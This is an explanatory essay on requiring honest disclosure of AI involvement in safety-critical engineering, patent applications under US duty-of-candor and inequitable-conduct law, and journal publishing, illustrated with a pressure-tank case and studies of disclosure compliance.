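# Enforcing Honest Disclosure of AI Involvement in Safety-Critical Science and Engineering

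## What disclosing AI involvement means and what a disclosure rule consists of

Disclosing AI involvement means telling the people who will rely on a piece of scientific or engineering work what part an AI system played in producing it. Any part counts, from correcting grammar to designing the experiment or writing the argument. A disclosure can be a single line in a paper's acknowledgements or much longer. *ACORN* (Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) proposes a checklist of 17 core items, including which system the researchers used, what instructions they gave it and who made each decision.

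People who submit papers, patents, drug applications or safety arguments are increasingly asked to disclose AI involvement. Many leave the statement out, and many others write something uninformative, such as "We used AI tools in preparing this document", which is true of most technical writing in 2026. Recipients need candor, which means telling them what they need to know to judge the work, including what counts against it. In safety-critical fields, where a wrong dose or a missed failure can kill people, an accurate statement can still fall well short of that.

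### How much of the work AI now does

AI help with text is close to universal in some fields. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers published in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing, based on how often more than a million papers used words that language models favour. The estimate depends on projecting pre-2023 word use forward, and some authors may have picked up the models' vocabulary themselves.

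AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps such as writing code, running it and revising it based on the result, came into wide use later. The physicist Contaldi (2026) counted submissions to arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before publication. Submissions reached a record 40,363 in September 2026, and mathematics papers outside computer science rose from 3,945 to 8,203 within a year. The growth rate increased two to four months after the release of models built for long autonomous work. Papers that an agent helped to produce cannot be identified from submission counts, so the evidence linking the growth to agents is its timing and its pattern across fields.

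Evidence on AI use in engineering is uneven and comes mostly from surveys by software vendors. In February 2026 the simulation company SimScale surveyed 350 senior engineering leaders. Manufacturing Dive reported that about 69% of them had adopted AI assistants and that some had begun to use autonomous agents for simulation. SimScale's chief executive conceded in *How Engineering Leaders Can Avoid AI Pilot Purgatory* (Heiny, 2026) that few firms have mature programmes. Adoption was lower in construction. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) cited a survey of 1,000 professionals in architecture, engineering and construction, 27% of whom used AI in their operations. Allwork.Space (2026) reported that 86% of US engineers use AI and 6% fully trust it.

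### Four kinds of involvement

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the AI-use statements in 160 papers submitted to the 2027 edition of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They sorted 159 of them by the AI's largest role. The AI helped with the text in 61 papers, with code in 37, and with the research itself (ideas, analysis, interpretation) in 37. In the other 24, it did research work largely on its own. No paper reported using no AI. Similar categories work for engineering, where an AI system can edit text, produce data or code, make design or analytic choices, or carry out the work as an agent. The categories are useful because a careful reader would respond differently to each.

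Learning that an AI system edited the text gives a reader little reason to reassess a paper, because editing the prose doesn't change the quality of the science. The reader does have reason to check that the references exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimated that 0.39% of citations on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server used mainly in the social sciences, were invented in August 2025, and linked invented citations to heavier AI use.

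A reader will want to run code that an AI produced, preferably on a problem with a known answer, but with AI-produced data the reader has to ask what real measurements it stands in for. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks. Respondents rated it most necessary for generating synthetic data and thought it was rarely needed for tasks such as editing for readability.

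Design and analytic choices are harder to see, because the code can run perfectly while the conclusion depends on a decision made before anyone ran it. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek describe a study, conducted without AI, in which 71 research teams analysed the same data on immigration and public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse, apparently because they specified their statistical models differently. A reader who learns that an AI system chose the statistical model should ask which alternatives it tried and what results they gave. An agent can run dozens of analyses in an afternoon, so it has become easy to report only the most convenient one.

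An agent can do all of this with a person further removed from the work. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by who runs the code. A person has to run the code a chatbot writes and look at the output, whereas an agent runs the code itself and acts on the results, so many small decisions go unseen. A single adjective therefore can't tell readers which steps a person looked at. Contaldi's own paper is a good example of a more detailed disclosure. An agent did the retrieval, statistics, figures and first draft in about 3.75 hours, with 176 tool calls and some 60 interactions with the author, who specified the questions, reviewed the analysis and took responsibility for the content. Readers can calculate from this that the agent took roughly three actions for every intervention by the author.

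Most statements are much vaguer. Leysen and colleagues point out that saying AI "helped" run experiments could describe any share of the work, and that "assist with writing this paper" could mean polishing sentences or doing part of the research.

### Three purposes

A recipient may want a disclosure for three different reasons, and a statement that serves one can be worthless for another.

The most obvious use of a disclosure is to judge reliability, which means deciding how much to check and where to look first. For this, the recipient needs to know what the AI did and what a person did to test it, but the brand of the model hardly matters.

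Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, cite the argument that undisclosed AI use distorts the scientific record by hiding who did which part of the work. Journals already hold that an AI system cannot be an author, so a named human has to answer for whatever it contributed. Signing the paper does not show that the person can do this. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, distinguishes a record of AI use from what he calls authorial warrant, the capacity to understand, justify and defend a particular claim. He tests for it in practice by whether the contributor can reconstruct the reasoning. An author could meet every disclosure requirement in force and still fail that test on the paper's central claim.

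Tracing errors matters only later, when someone finds a fault in a tool. Suppose a model version misreads temperature tables that mix Celsius and Fahrenheit. Every analysis that relied on it for such tables is now suspect, and the mistakes will be more alike than those of a hundred separate engineers. A regulator with thousands of files can find the affected ones only if each file records the model, its version and the date. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek's checklist includes the exact model identifier. Most of the ICLR authors wrote only "generative AI tools", so their statements would be useless for this kind of search.

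### The parts of a disclosure rule

An invented case shows how a rule works. An engineer must convince an inspectorate that a cylindrical steel tank for compressed air is safe. The tank has a radius of 1 metre, a wall 20 millimetres thick and a working pressure of 2 megapascals, about twenty times atmospheric pressure. The stress in the wall of a thin cylinder is the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness, *pr/t*, which here comes to 100 megapascals. The design code permits up to 140 megapascals for this steel.

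Stress is higher where a pipe joins the wall, and repeated filling and emptying can crack the weld there. The engineer has an AI agent analyze this joint. The agent divides the tank into small elements in a computer model, chooses their size, assumes 1,000 pressure cycles over the tank's life, runs the model forty times and writes the report. The engineer redoes the wall calculation by hand, corrects two sentences and submits the analysis.

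The **trigger** is the condition under which a rule requires disclosure. If the trigger is any use of AI, the engineer must report using the agent, but a colleague who ran a grammar checker must report that too, and the inspectorate receives many near-identical statements. Something similar has happened at conferences, where Mohapatra and Pruthi found that authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code, uses for which researchers think disclosure is less necessary.

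A narrower trigger covers only AI use that is material, meaning important enough to affect the recipient's decision (each legal system sets that threshold differently). The engineer would have to disclose the 1,000-cycle assumption but not the grammar checker. The weakness is that the engineer decides what is material, and one who never noticed the assumption will not report it. Mirończuk describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini that makes disclosure mandatory when AI use is "intentional and substantial", optional for uses such as editing or finding references, and unnecessary for incidental ones. Mohapatra and Pruthi would go further and specify whether disclosure is mandatory, recommended or optional for individual research tasks. A list of tasks leaves the author less to judge, but somebody has to keep it current.

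The next part is **attestation**, a statement signed by a named person who answers for its truth. A candid attestation would name the agent and its version, list what it did, and say what the signer checked: "I checked the wall stress by hand. I did not check the number of pressure cycles." Few people volunteer what they did not check. Disclosure statements in research papers often don't even accept responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi found no acceptance of responsibility in 98% of the statements at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and in 77% of those at ICLR 2026.

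**Verification** is any way of checking the disclosure that does not rely on the word of the person who made it. The inspector needs a provenance record, made during the work, of which system produced what, when, and who reviewed it. Rerunning the stress model would test the result but would not show who chose the 1,000 cycles or whether anyone reviewed the choice. Honest engineers need the record too. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had written with AI help often misremembered, a week later, which ideas and sentences were their own. The errors were most frequent when human and machine had mixed their work. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek propose that the agent draft the disclosure from the project's conversation history and that the researchers correct and approve it.

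A **sanction** is what a person or organisation loses when a disclosure turns out to be false or missing. The inspectorate could withdraw its approval and shut down the tank, or a licensing board could suspend the engineer. The choice matters because closing the tank mainly hurts the owner, who may have known nothing about the agent.

Finally, a **safe harbour** is a promise of reduced or no punishment for those who report promptly and honestly. Suppose that six months after approval the engineer learns that the plant fills the tank four times a day. The tank has gone through about 730 of its 1,000 cycles and will pass the limit in a little over two months. If reporting the mistake would mean a suspended licence, the engineer has a strong reason to keep quiet. Under a safe harbour the engineer can report it, and the inspectorate can have the weld examined before the tank reaches its limit.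 The promise should not protect people who confess only after an inspector has started asking questions, because that would reward waiting.

### Work that others can check and work they cannot

A respectable argument against disclosure rules is that work should be judged on its merits, regardless of who or what produced it. That argument is nearly right in one area of science.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, posted a five-page mathematics paper signed "Claude, Anthropic" that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is set in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space in which length and angle behave much as they do in ordinary geometry. It is whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a rule that moves the points of the space without stretching any of them beyond a fixed factor) maps some smaller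 closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that does not, which proves that the answer is no. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the paper's closing note in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). According to the note, an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording.

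A reader can judge whether the theorem is true without relying on that note. The proof also exists in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that mechanically checks the logic of an argument. Such a program must be given every step, however trivial, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the auditing site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it.

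A checker confirms that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims, as *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) notes of machine-checked results in general. Go Check Yourself traced the definitions back to the standard library and found that they match the Hilbert-space problem. It also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, and the proof failed, as it should, because the theorem is false without that requirement.

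The authors' reputations would have been a poor substitute for these checks. In 2013 two specialists, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo, announced the opposite answer, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped to settle the question for a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, posted a paper that also reached the opposite answer. Disclosure is still useful here for assigning credit and responsibility, because a proof checker such as Lean cannot confirm that the model found the argument on 14 November or show how much the researchers contributed.

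Some safety documents are hard to check, so readers rely on what they know about how the authors did the work. If the authors used an AI agent and didn't disclose it, readers are wrong about how the work was done. In a toxicology summary, for example, a drug company might condense forty animal studies into a few pages and name the highest dose that did no harm. Readers could repeat the work by reading all forty studies, but the summary is meant to spare them that. A hazard analysis lists the ways in which a chemical plant could fail. No program can certify that the list is complete, and readers can't tell from the page whether a hazard was overlooked. Much the same applies to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

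An accurate disclosure would change what reviewers do. If an AI system only summarized the studies, a reviewer can pick five at random and compare them with the summary. If it also chose which studies to include, the reviewer has to search for the ones it left out. If it drew up the list of hazards, a second team can make its own list before seeing the first.

Most engineering falls between the theorem and the hazard list in how easily it can be checked, and the parts of a single document often differ. The inspector can confirm the stress in the tank wall with one line of arithmetic, and another engineer can rebuild the model of the pipe joint given time. But recalculation can't show whether the figure of 1,000 cycles is wrong, because it is a guess about how the plant will use the tank. The inspector has little reason to call the plant about it unless the engineer discloses that an agent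 supplied the number and nobody checked it.

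## Patent applications: a duty to disclose what is material, enforced in court

A patent examiner is in much the same position as the inspector with the air tank. The examiner must decide whether an invention deserves a patent, normally without hearing from anyone who opposes it, and knows far less than the applicant about where the invention came from. A US patent defines the invention in numbered sentences called claims, and its owner can sue anyone who makes, uses or sells what they describe. To get a patent, the applicant must show, among other things, that the invention is new and would not have been obvious to an ordinary engineer or chemist. Applicants often have the best evidence against their own applications, and US law requires them to disclose it.

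### The duty and the signature

Rule 56 of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) (37 CFR 1.56) imposes a duty of candor and good faith on the people behind an application, who must disclose everything they know to be material to patentability. *The Case for Eliminating Patent Law's Inequitable Conduct Defense* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how the office has changed its definition of "material" over the years. Since 1992, information has been material if it would establish on its face that a claim is unpatentable, or if it is inconsistent with a position the applicant has taken, unless it merely repeats what the office already has. Most of what applicants disclose is prior art, meaning earlier patents, papers and products that bear on whether the invention is new.

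The duty falls on each inventor, each attorney or agent who prepares or argues the application, and every other individual on the applicant's side who is substantively involved. PLI's *Litigation Issues Relevant to Patent Prosecution* (2011), a guide for patent lawyers, gives the example of a scientific adviser who owed the duty because he had supplied a supporting declaration. These people need to disclose only what they know and do not have to search for prior art. *Unenforceability* (Petherbridge, Rantanen and Wagner, 2013) suggests that some applicants who search little may be practising a form of wilful blindness.

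Rule 56 covers omissions, while a second rule, 37 CFR 11.18, covers the statements applicants submit. A person must sign nearly every paper filed with the patent office. By presenting it, the signer certifies that its statements are true as far as they know, and that they have made an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. A knowing falsehood can bring criminal penalties. The office can also strike the paper, end the proceeding or refer a lawyer for discipline.

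### What applicants must report about AI

That April, USPTO (2024) issued practice guidance on how both rules apply to AI. Applicants may use AI tools to draft anything they file and have no general duty to report it unless the office asks, but they must disclose any use that is material to patentability. The office's examples concern inventorship. For instance, a drafting tool might add a variant of the invention that none of the inventors thought of, and the applicant might then claim it. If it is unclear whether a human contributed enough to a claim, the prompts and outputs may be material, in which case the applicant should submit them.

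The signer's obligations do not depend on materiality. Whoever presents a paper must have read and checked it, and trusting an AI tool to be accurate is not a reasonable inquiry. An AI system cannot sign a paper, insert a person's signature, or hold a filing account. If a tool compiles the list of prior art, the signer must review every reference and remove the irrelevant ones.

Requiring disclosure only when AI use is material to patentability spares examiners the near-identical statements about grammar and polishing that fill conference papers. The rule is narrow, though, because patentability and reliability are different questions. A chemist deciding whether to trust a procedure in a patent will usually get no warning that an AI system wrote it, only the assurance that a named person has taken responsibility for the text.

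### When an AI system proposes the compound

The office's reasoning on inventorship rested partly on guidance from February 2024, which required a human to contribute significantly to every claim. Examiners were to judge this by the Pannu factors, a test courts had developed for deciding whether people are joint inventors. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach in November 2025. The Pannu factors now apply only to joint inventorship among humans. When one person works with an AI system, examiners ask whether that person conceived the invention, as they would if no AI had been involved.

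Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. The system returns one structure and a way to make it. The chemist makes the compound and finds that it works. The chemist's company then claims the compound in a patent application and names the chemist as sole inventor.

If a human colleague had supplied the structure, that colleague would have a strong claim to be the inventor. The AI system cannot be the inventor, because the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only natural persons can be inventors. The compound therefore has an inventor only if the chemist conceived it. Courts define conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

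The company can argue that it has nothing to disclose because the chemist had exactly such an idea after reading the output. The chemist knew the structure and how to make it, which took only ordinary skill. This argument gains support from the USPTO's comparison of AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, which may generate ideas and still be tools.

A competitor would reply that the idea formed outside the chemist's mind and that the chemist merely recognised its value. On that view, nobody conceived the compound, and the claim has no lawful inventor. The USPTO's comparison assumes the point in dispute, since it describes AI systems as tools of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention".

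The November 2025 notice does not mention disclosure, change Rule 56 or withdraw the April 2024 practice guidance. If the people behind the application know that the machine produced the structure before any human had it in mind, the prompts and outputs are directly relevant to whether the chemist is the inventor. It would be cautious to submit them, along with evidence of anything the chemist did to define the problem or alter the structure. A company that prefers the first argument can stay silent, and the office will probably not notice. The office presumes that the named inventors are the real ones, and its instruction to reject claims where the application lists an AI system as an inventor does not apply when the applicant names only humans.

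The patent office's guidance does not bind judges, so a court will have to decide whether recognising a machine's answer counts as conception. It will also have to decide how much of the exchange with the system an applicant must disclose. An agent may have considered thousands of molecules, and the decisive exchange could be practically impossible to find in a complete log.

### Predicted results and performed experiments

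A US patent application may describe experiments that nobody has performed. Patent lawyers call these prophetic examples, as opposed to working examples, which report real results. A company that has tested one compound might predict how fifty related ones would behave and use the predictions to support a broader claim.

By convention, patent applications describe predicted results in the present tense ("the compound reduces tumour volume") and actual results in the past tense ("the compound reduced tumour volume"). Readers from outside patent law can easily miss this distinction. A language model can also use the wrong tense, because it was trained on many laboratory reports written in the past tense. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Promega* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld a finding that applicants had misled the patent office by writing in the past tense about an experiment they had not performed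 as described.

The USPTO therefore tells applicants who draft prophetic examples with AI to help readers distinguish them from real ones. They should do this before filing, since a later correction may count as new matter, which an applicant cannot add. Proofreading won't catch a prophetic example wrongly written in the past tense, because it reads like a real one, so somebody has to compare each example with the laboratory's records. Readers may learn little even from a correctly marked prediction, since applicants have no general duty to say whether it came from a chemist's judgement, a tested simulation or a chatbot.

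### How a court punishes concealment

Examiners have difficulty discovering what an applicant has withheld. Metro, Moshiri and Avery measured how thoroughly the patent office had examined patents by the number of official responses it sent the applicant. They found that rulings of unenforceability barely varied with that number, and they attribute such rulings to the applicant's own conduct.

Instead, competitors enforce the duty to disclose. A company sued for infringement can plead inequitable conduct, a defence that the applicant obtained the patent by deceiving the patent office. The company can then demand internal documents and question the inventors under oath. The disclosure is therefore checked years after the application, at the expense of a defendant with a strong reason to look for deception.

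The Federal Circuit set the current test in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), a case about glucose test strips for people with diabetes. Abbott, the patent owner, had told the USPTO how a skilled reader would understand one of its earlier patents, but had not disclosed that it had told the European Patent Office something contradictory. The judges were sharply divided on the law, with six joining the majority opinion, four joining the dissent and one writing separately, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Increased Need for Experts in the Wake of the Federal Circuit*.

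According to *The Return of the Plague* (Avery, Kempf and Liang, 2018), a defendant must now show first that the applicant withheld or misrepresented something material. "Material" has a narrower meaning here than in Rule 56. The information must be a but-for cause of the patent, meaning that the office would not have allowed the claim had it known. A document that would only have prompted another round of argument is not enough.

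The court made an exception for affirmative acts of egregious misconduct, such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit. Such acts are material even if the patent office would have granted the patent anyway. Simply failing to mention prior art does not normally qualify.

The defendant must also prove specific intent to deceive. For a withheld document, this means that the applicant knew of it, knew it was material and deliberately decided to withhold it. Gross negligence is not enough. A judge may infer intent from the circumstances, but only if deceit is the single most reasonable inference from the evidence. *Therasense* ended judges' practice of letting strong proof of materiality make up for weak proof of intent. The defendant needs clear and convincing evidence, although the judge applies the lower standard of "more likely than not" when deciding whether the office would have refused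 the claim.

If a defendant proves the deception, the whole patent becomes unenforceable, including claims the deception did not affect, a remedy the court compared to an atomic bomb. Related patents may also become unenforceable, and the owner may face antitrust suits.

If a court decided that no human had conceived the AI-proposed compound, materiality would be fairly easy to prove, because the office could not lawfully have allowed the claim. Intent would be much harder to prove. A chemist who sincerely regarded the AI system as a tool did not mean to deceive anyone, and since November 2025 the chemist can cite the office's own guidance in support. The competitor might do better to challenge the claim directly for lacking a true inventor, which requires no proof of intent but leaves the patent's other claims in force. If the chemist had sworn to a backdated notebook sketch of the molecule,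 however, that would look much more like an unmistakably false affidavit.

### Two agencies, two stories

*Belcher Pharmaceuticals v. Hospira* (2021) shows what evidence of intent can look like. Belcher sought a patent on an injectable form of adrenaline with a pH (a measure of acidity) between 2.8 and 3.3. When the examiner objected that the range was obvious, Belcher replied that the range was critical because it unexpectedly limited a chemical change that weakens the drug. The examiner accepted this and allowed the patent.

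Belcher was also seeking approval for the drug from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where novelty was a disadvantage. It had told the FDA that the same range was old, and had relied on an existing product to support its application. Belcher's chief science officer took part in both filings. He knew of that product, and the company had tested another one on the market, but Belcher told the patent examiner about neither. The officer later testified that he had thought both products irrelevant. The trial judge did not believe him and held the patent unenforceable, and the Federal Circuit agreed.

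The FDA file gave the court statements that Belcher had written for an agency whose interests differed from the patent office's. Few applicants leave such useful evidence, but courts do occasionally strike down patents on medical and food products for inequitable conduct. *Inequitable Conduct and Invalidation of Patents Related to FDA-Regulated Products* (2023) counted 34 such patents between October 2004 and the end of 2021, including 15 on drugs and 10 on devices. The USPTO now tells parties to correct the record promptly if they discover that a position they took before it or another government agency was wrong or inconsistent with their other statements.

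The same comparison could expose a concealed AI contribution. A drug company might tell investors or a regulator that its AI platform designed a molecule, but credit a chemist with the idea in its patent application. A competitor's lawyers would read both statements and could notice the contradiction.

Defendants often fail when they lack a second account. Harness IP, a law firm, reports that Amazon could not defeat a patent on voice-controlled shopping lists in *Freshub v. Amazon* (2024). The patent office had been told that the applicant abandoned an application unintentionally. The parties agreed that this statement was material, but Amazon lacked clear and convincing evidence that it was false. Crowell & Moring's *What US Patent Holders Need to Know About Inequitable Conduct Right Now* describes another case, in which a judge found inequitable conduct without a trial and the Federal Circuit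 overturned the finding because the evidence of intent was open to dispute.

A patent owner's misconduct during a lawsuit can help the other side prove intent to deceive the patent office. In *Regeneron v. Merus* (2017), the trial judge inferred that intent largely from such misconduct, and a divided appeal panel agreed. The full court declined to rehear the case. Judge Newman dissented, arguing, according to the law firm Klarquist's summary, that misconduct in litigation should not extinguish a property right.

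### Whether the threat produced candor

The penalty is severe but rarely imposed. From 1983 to 2010, the Federal Circuit found inequitable conduct about two and a half times a year, according to studies cited in Rantanen's *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct* (2013). Accusations were far more common, though less common than the judges in *Therasense* believed. They cited an estimate that 80% of infringement cases included one. Rantanen traced that figure to a lawyers' association's 1988 position paper, which contained no data.

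The judges also relied on a 2009 study by Christian Mammen, which reported that accusations rose from 4% of patent cases in 2000 to 40% in 2008. Mammen had counted court documents in a commercial database, and Rantanen showed that the database had grown greatly over those years. A search for "chicken" returned 285 documents for 2000 and 1,610 for 2008. Rantanen instead counted cases in which the defendant had filed an answer, and found the phrase "inequitable conduct" in 26% of them in 2000, 41% in 2008 and 21% in 2012. Some of these were token mentions in a list of defences.

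*The Exergen and Therasense Effects* (Swanson, 2014) compared how often defendants pleaded the defence, and how often they proved it, before and after two rulings: *Therasense*, and *Exergen v. Wal-Mart* (2009), which required defendants to specify the who, what, when, where and how of the alleged deception. Swanson found that both rulings had reduced use of the defence and that *Therasense* was probably unnecessary. Johnson reports Swanson's estimate that the defence succeeds in about 9% of the cases in which a court decides the issue. Mammen's earlier figure of 0.14% measures success on appeal as a share of all patent cases, most of which settle. Johnson adds that Rantanen and Petherbridge later found a calculation error in Swanson's work that leaves its results uncertain, so the 9% is a rough guide at best.

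None of these figures measures how honest applicants are. A study by Petherbridge and colleagues in the *Washington and Lee Law Review* came closer. It compared 95 patents that the Federal Circuit had found unenforceable by May 2010 with four other groups: a random sample of 1,000 litigated patents, a random sample of 1,000 patents in general, 235 patents that the court had struck down as obvious, and 80 that it had struck down for describing the invention inadequately. They reasoned that if the doctrine catches people who take risks with the patent office, the patents it targets should look valuable and thinly disclosed.

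That is roughly what they found. The unenforceable patents had spent longer in examination than any other group and had more claims than most groups, yet cited significantly fewer pieces of prior art than the litigated or invalid patents. The researchers concluded that courts were not striking patents down at random and that the doctrine ought to encourage applicants to disclose more.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The defence is often based on withheld prior art, so the losing patents were partly selected for having few citations. The authors also could not rule out that litigators target patents with few citations, whether or not anyone deceived the patent office. Above all, they studied patents whose owners had been caught. Showing that the threat produced candor would require knowing how often applicants in general withhold material information, and how that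 changed when the penalty became easier or harder to impose.

There is more reason to think that the threat led applicants to submit too many references. The *Therasense* majority complained that lawyers "regularly bury PTO examiners with a deluge of prior art references", most of them of marginal value. Johnson explains that applicants add references because doing so costs little and omitting one might lose them the patent. Applicants also avoid explaining why a reference matters, since a future opponent could use the explanation against them. As a result, examiners get long lists with little guidance. However, there was little evidence of the size of the effect, and Petherbridge and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had yet tested the claim of over-disclosure against data.

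Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat's study of more than a thousand applications, *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* (2010), found that examiners rarely used the applicant's references to reject claims and relied almost exclusively on prior art they had found themselves. Applicants burying important references in long lists may be part of the reason. Another possible reason, more favourable to applicants, is that lawyers who know about an earlier invention draft the claims to avoid it before the examiner sees the reference.

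AI makes over-disclosure even easier. A tool can add hundreds of references in minutes, and the USPTO warned in 2024 that unchecked use could overwhelm the office. Presenting such a list without reviewing it may breach the signer's certification. An applicant who fears an accusation about inventorship could also submit ten thousand pages of chat logs without comment, which would ease that fear but give the examiner almost no useful information.

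### Arguments over the stricter standard

Supporters of *Therasense* argue that such a severe penalty calls for a demanding test. Before 2011, a defendant could sometimes win by showing that an applicant should have known a document mattered, and the owner could then no longer enforce any part of the patent. That penalty gave defendants reason to make even weak accusations, which also opened up years of internal files and made the patent owner look dishonest in front of a jury. They say a demanding test reserves the worst punishment for real fraud and gives careful applicants less reason to over-disclose.

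Swanson agrees that the defence needed restraint but thinks the court went too far. *Exergen* had already made weak accusations harder to plead, and both studies the court relied on were badly flawed. Swanson would return to the patent office's definition of materiality in Rule 56. As the law stands, an applicant can breach Rule 56 and still keep the patent if the office might have granted it anyway or the defendant cannot prove intent. In a 2013 case that Avery and colleagues cite, a federal judge in Texas thought the withheld prior art was material but reluctantly ruled for the patent owner because there was too little evidence of intent.

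Johnson would abolish the defence altogether. Johnson thinks *Therasense* made the defence harder to win but no less useful as a tactic, since a defendant can still run up costs and damage the other side's reputation. The patent office could instead enforce the duty through fines or discipline. This is attractive in principle, because a fine can be proportionate to the misconduct, whereas the defence makes the whole patent unenforceable. But the office would have trouble detecting violations, because it lacks a competitor's budget for reading internal email. The misconduct in *Belcher* came to light only because Hospira had a product to defend.

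The Rule 56 definition fits AI contributions better. Much of what an examiner would want to know is inconsistent with the applicant's position but doesn't clearly decide the outcome. One example is a log that contradicts the stated account of who invented what. A lower threshold would need a milder penalty, or applicants would respond by submitting more documents.

US patent law already has a safe harbour. Since the America Invents Act of 2011, a patent owner can ask the patent office for a supplemental examination to consider or correct information it missed in the original examination. This can protect the patent from a later charge of inequitable conduct over that information, but only if the examination ends before the owner sues. A company that finds an awkward AI log in its files can therefore repair most omissions this way.

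### Europe, and someone within reach

The European Patent Office has no comparable duty. Applicants who rely on an earlier filing elsewhere must supply the results of that office's search, and the European office can ask what prior art other offices have considered. An applicant who ignores such a request can lose the application, but no general rule requires applicants to volunteer everything material, and courts have no equivalent of inequitable conduct for punishing nondisclosure. The office relies more on its own searches and on competitors, who have nine months after grant to file an opposition. This works reasonably well for published prior art, which anyone can find, but it would work badly for a private exchange between a chemist and an AI system, which no literature search will turn up.

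American enforcement depends on having someone to hold responsible. An applicant abroad who files without a lawyer makes the same certification as anyone else, but the USPTO has little power over someone outside the country with no professional licence to lose. A 2026 rule requires applicants based outside the United States to act through a practitioner registered with the USPTO, so their filings are now signed by someone the office can suspend or exclude.

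The lawyer may still know very little about how the invention came about. A lawyer who receives a finished description from a laboratory overseas cannot tell whether an AI system proposed the compound, and Rule 56 does not require anyone to disclose what they do not know. The duty of reasonable inquiry helps only if the lawyer asks. The lawyer could ask each named inventor in writing which parts of the claimed invention came from an AI system, and keep the answers on file. This would take a few minutes, and it would make it hard for an inventor who lied to claim later that the subject never came up.

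## Academic publishing: what journals require and how often authors comply

Most leading journals now ask authors what an AI system contributed, much as a patent lawyer can ask inventors. But journals have little means of checking the answers, and no competitor will go to court for an author's chat logs, as one might in a patent dispute. Most of the evidence on how honestly authors answer comes from researchers who counted disclosure statements and, in a few cases, compared them with signs of AI use in the text.

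### One rule in many wordings

Academic publishers settled on a rule in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. An AI system cannot be an author, and human authors must declare that they used one and take responsibility for the whole paper. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) traces the rule to guidelines from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors on misconduct. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley updated their instructions to match.

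The publishers agreed less about what authors had to declare. *Bibliometric Analysis of Publisher and Journal Instructions to Authors on Generative-AI* (2023) records Elsevier's early wording, which covered only "the writing process" and expressly left out AI used to analyse data. Authors therefore had to declare using a chatbot to fix grammar, but not using AI to look for patterns in their results. The declaration went in a new section just before the references. Elsevier now acknowledges in its *Generative AI policies for journals* that researchers also use agents to synthesize literature, find gaps in it and generate ideas. The ICMJE has likewise moved from general advice to specific guidance on what to disclose and where, according to *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of journal editors in medical education.

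Three publishers revised their rules in August and September 2026, and the new rules differ. Springer Nature now focuses less on whether authors used AI than on how they used it and who supervised it, according to *施普林格·自然更新AI政策* (Feng, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. The publisher treats polishing language and cleaning data as low-risk, wants more transparency when AI suggests methods, identifies patterns or helps interpret results, and forbids authors to use AI to generate their conclusions. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer has also told at least one editorial board that every new submission will need an AI statement by the end of the year.

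The JAMA Network, which publishes the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and its sister journals, requires a specific disclosure of AI use in the acknowledgements. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) adds that authors may not use AI to generate references, opinion pieces or letters to the editor. Oxford University Press asks authors to be transparent about "any significant use". Its *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports that 74% of respondents in its survey of more than 2,600 researchers were unclear about what they should disclose.

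### Counting the statements

He and Bu examined 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields in a standard citation ranking. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 27 banned AI, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and the other 1,529 had no policy they could identify. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing, about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of that period to 0.43% two years later. They estimated that even then, about forty papers showed statistical signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it.

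Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of the journals studied had one. If the full set of papers was split between journals with and without a policy in about the same proportion, authors whose journals required disclosure were no more likely to disclose than those whose journals had no rule.

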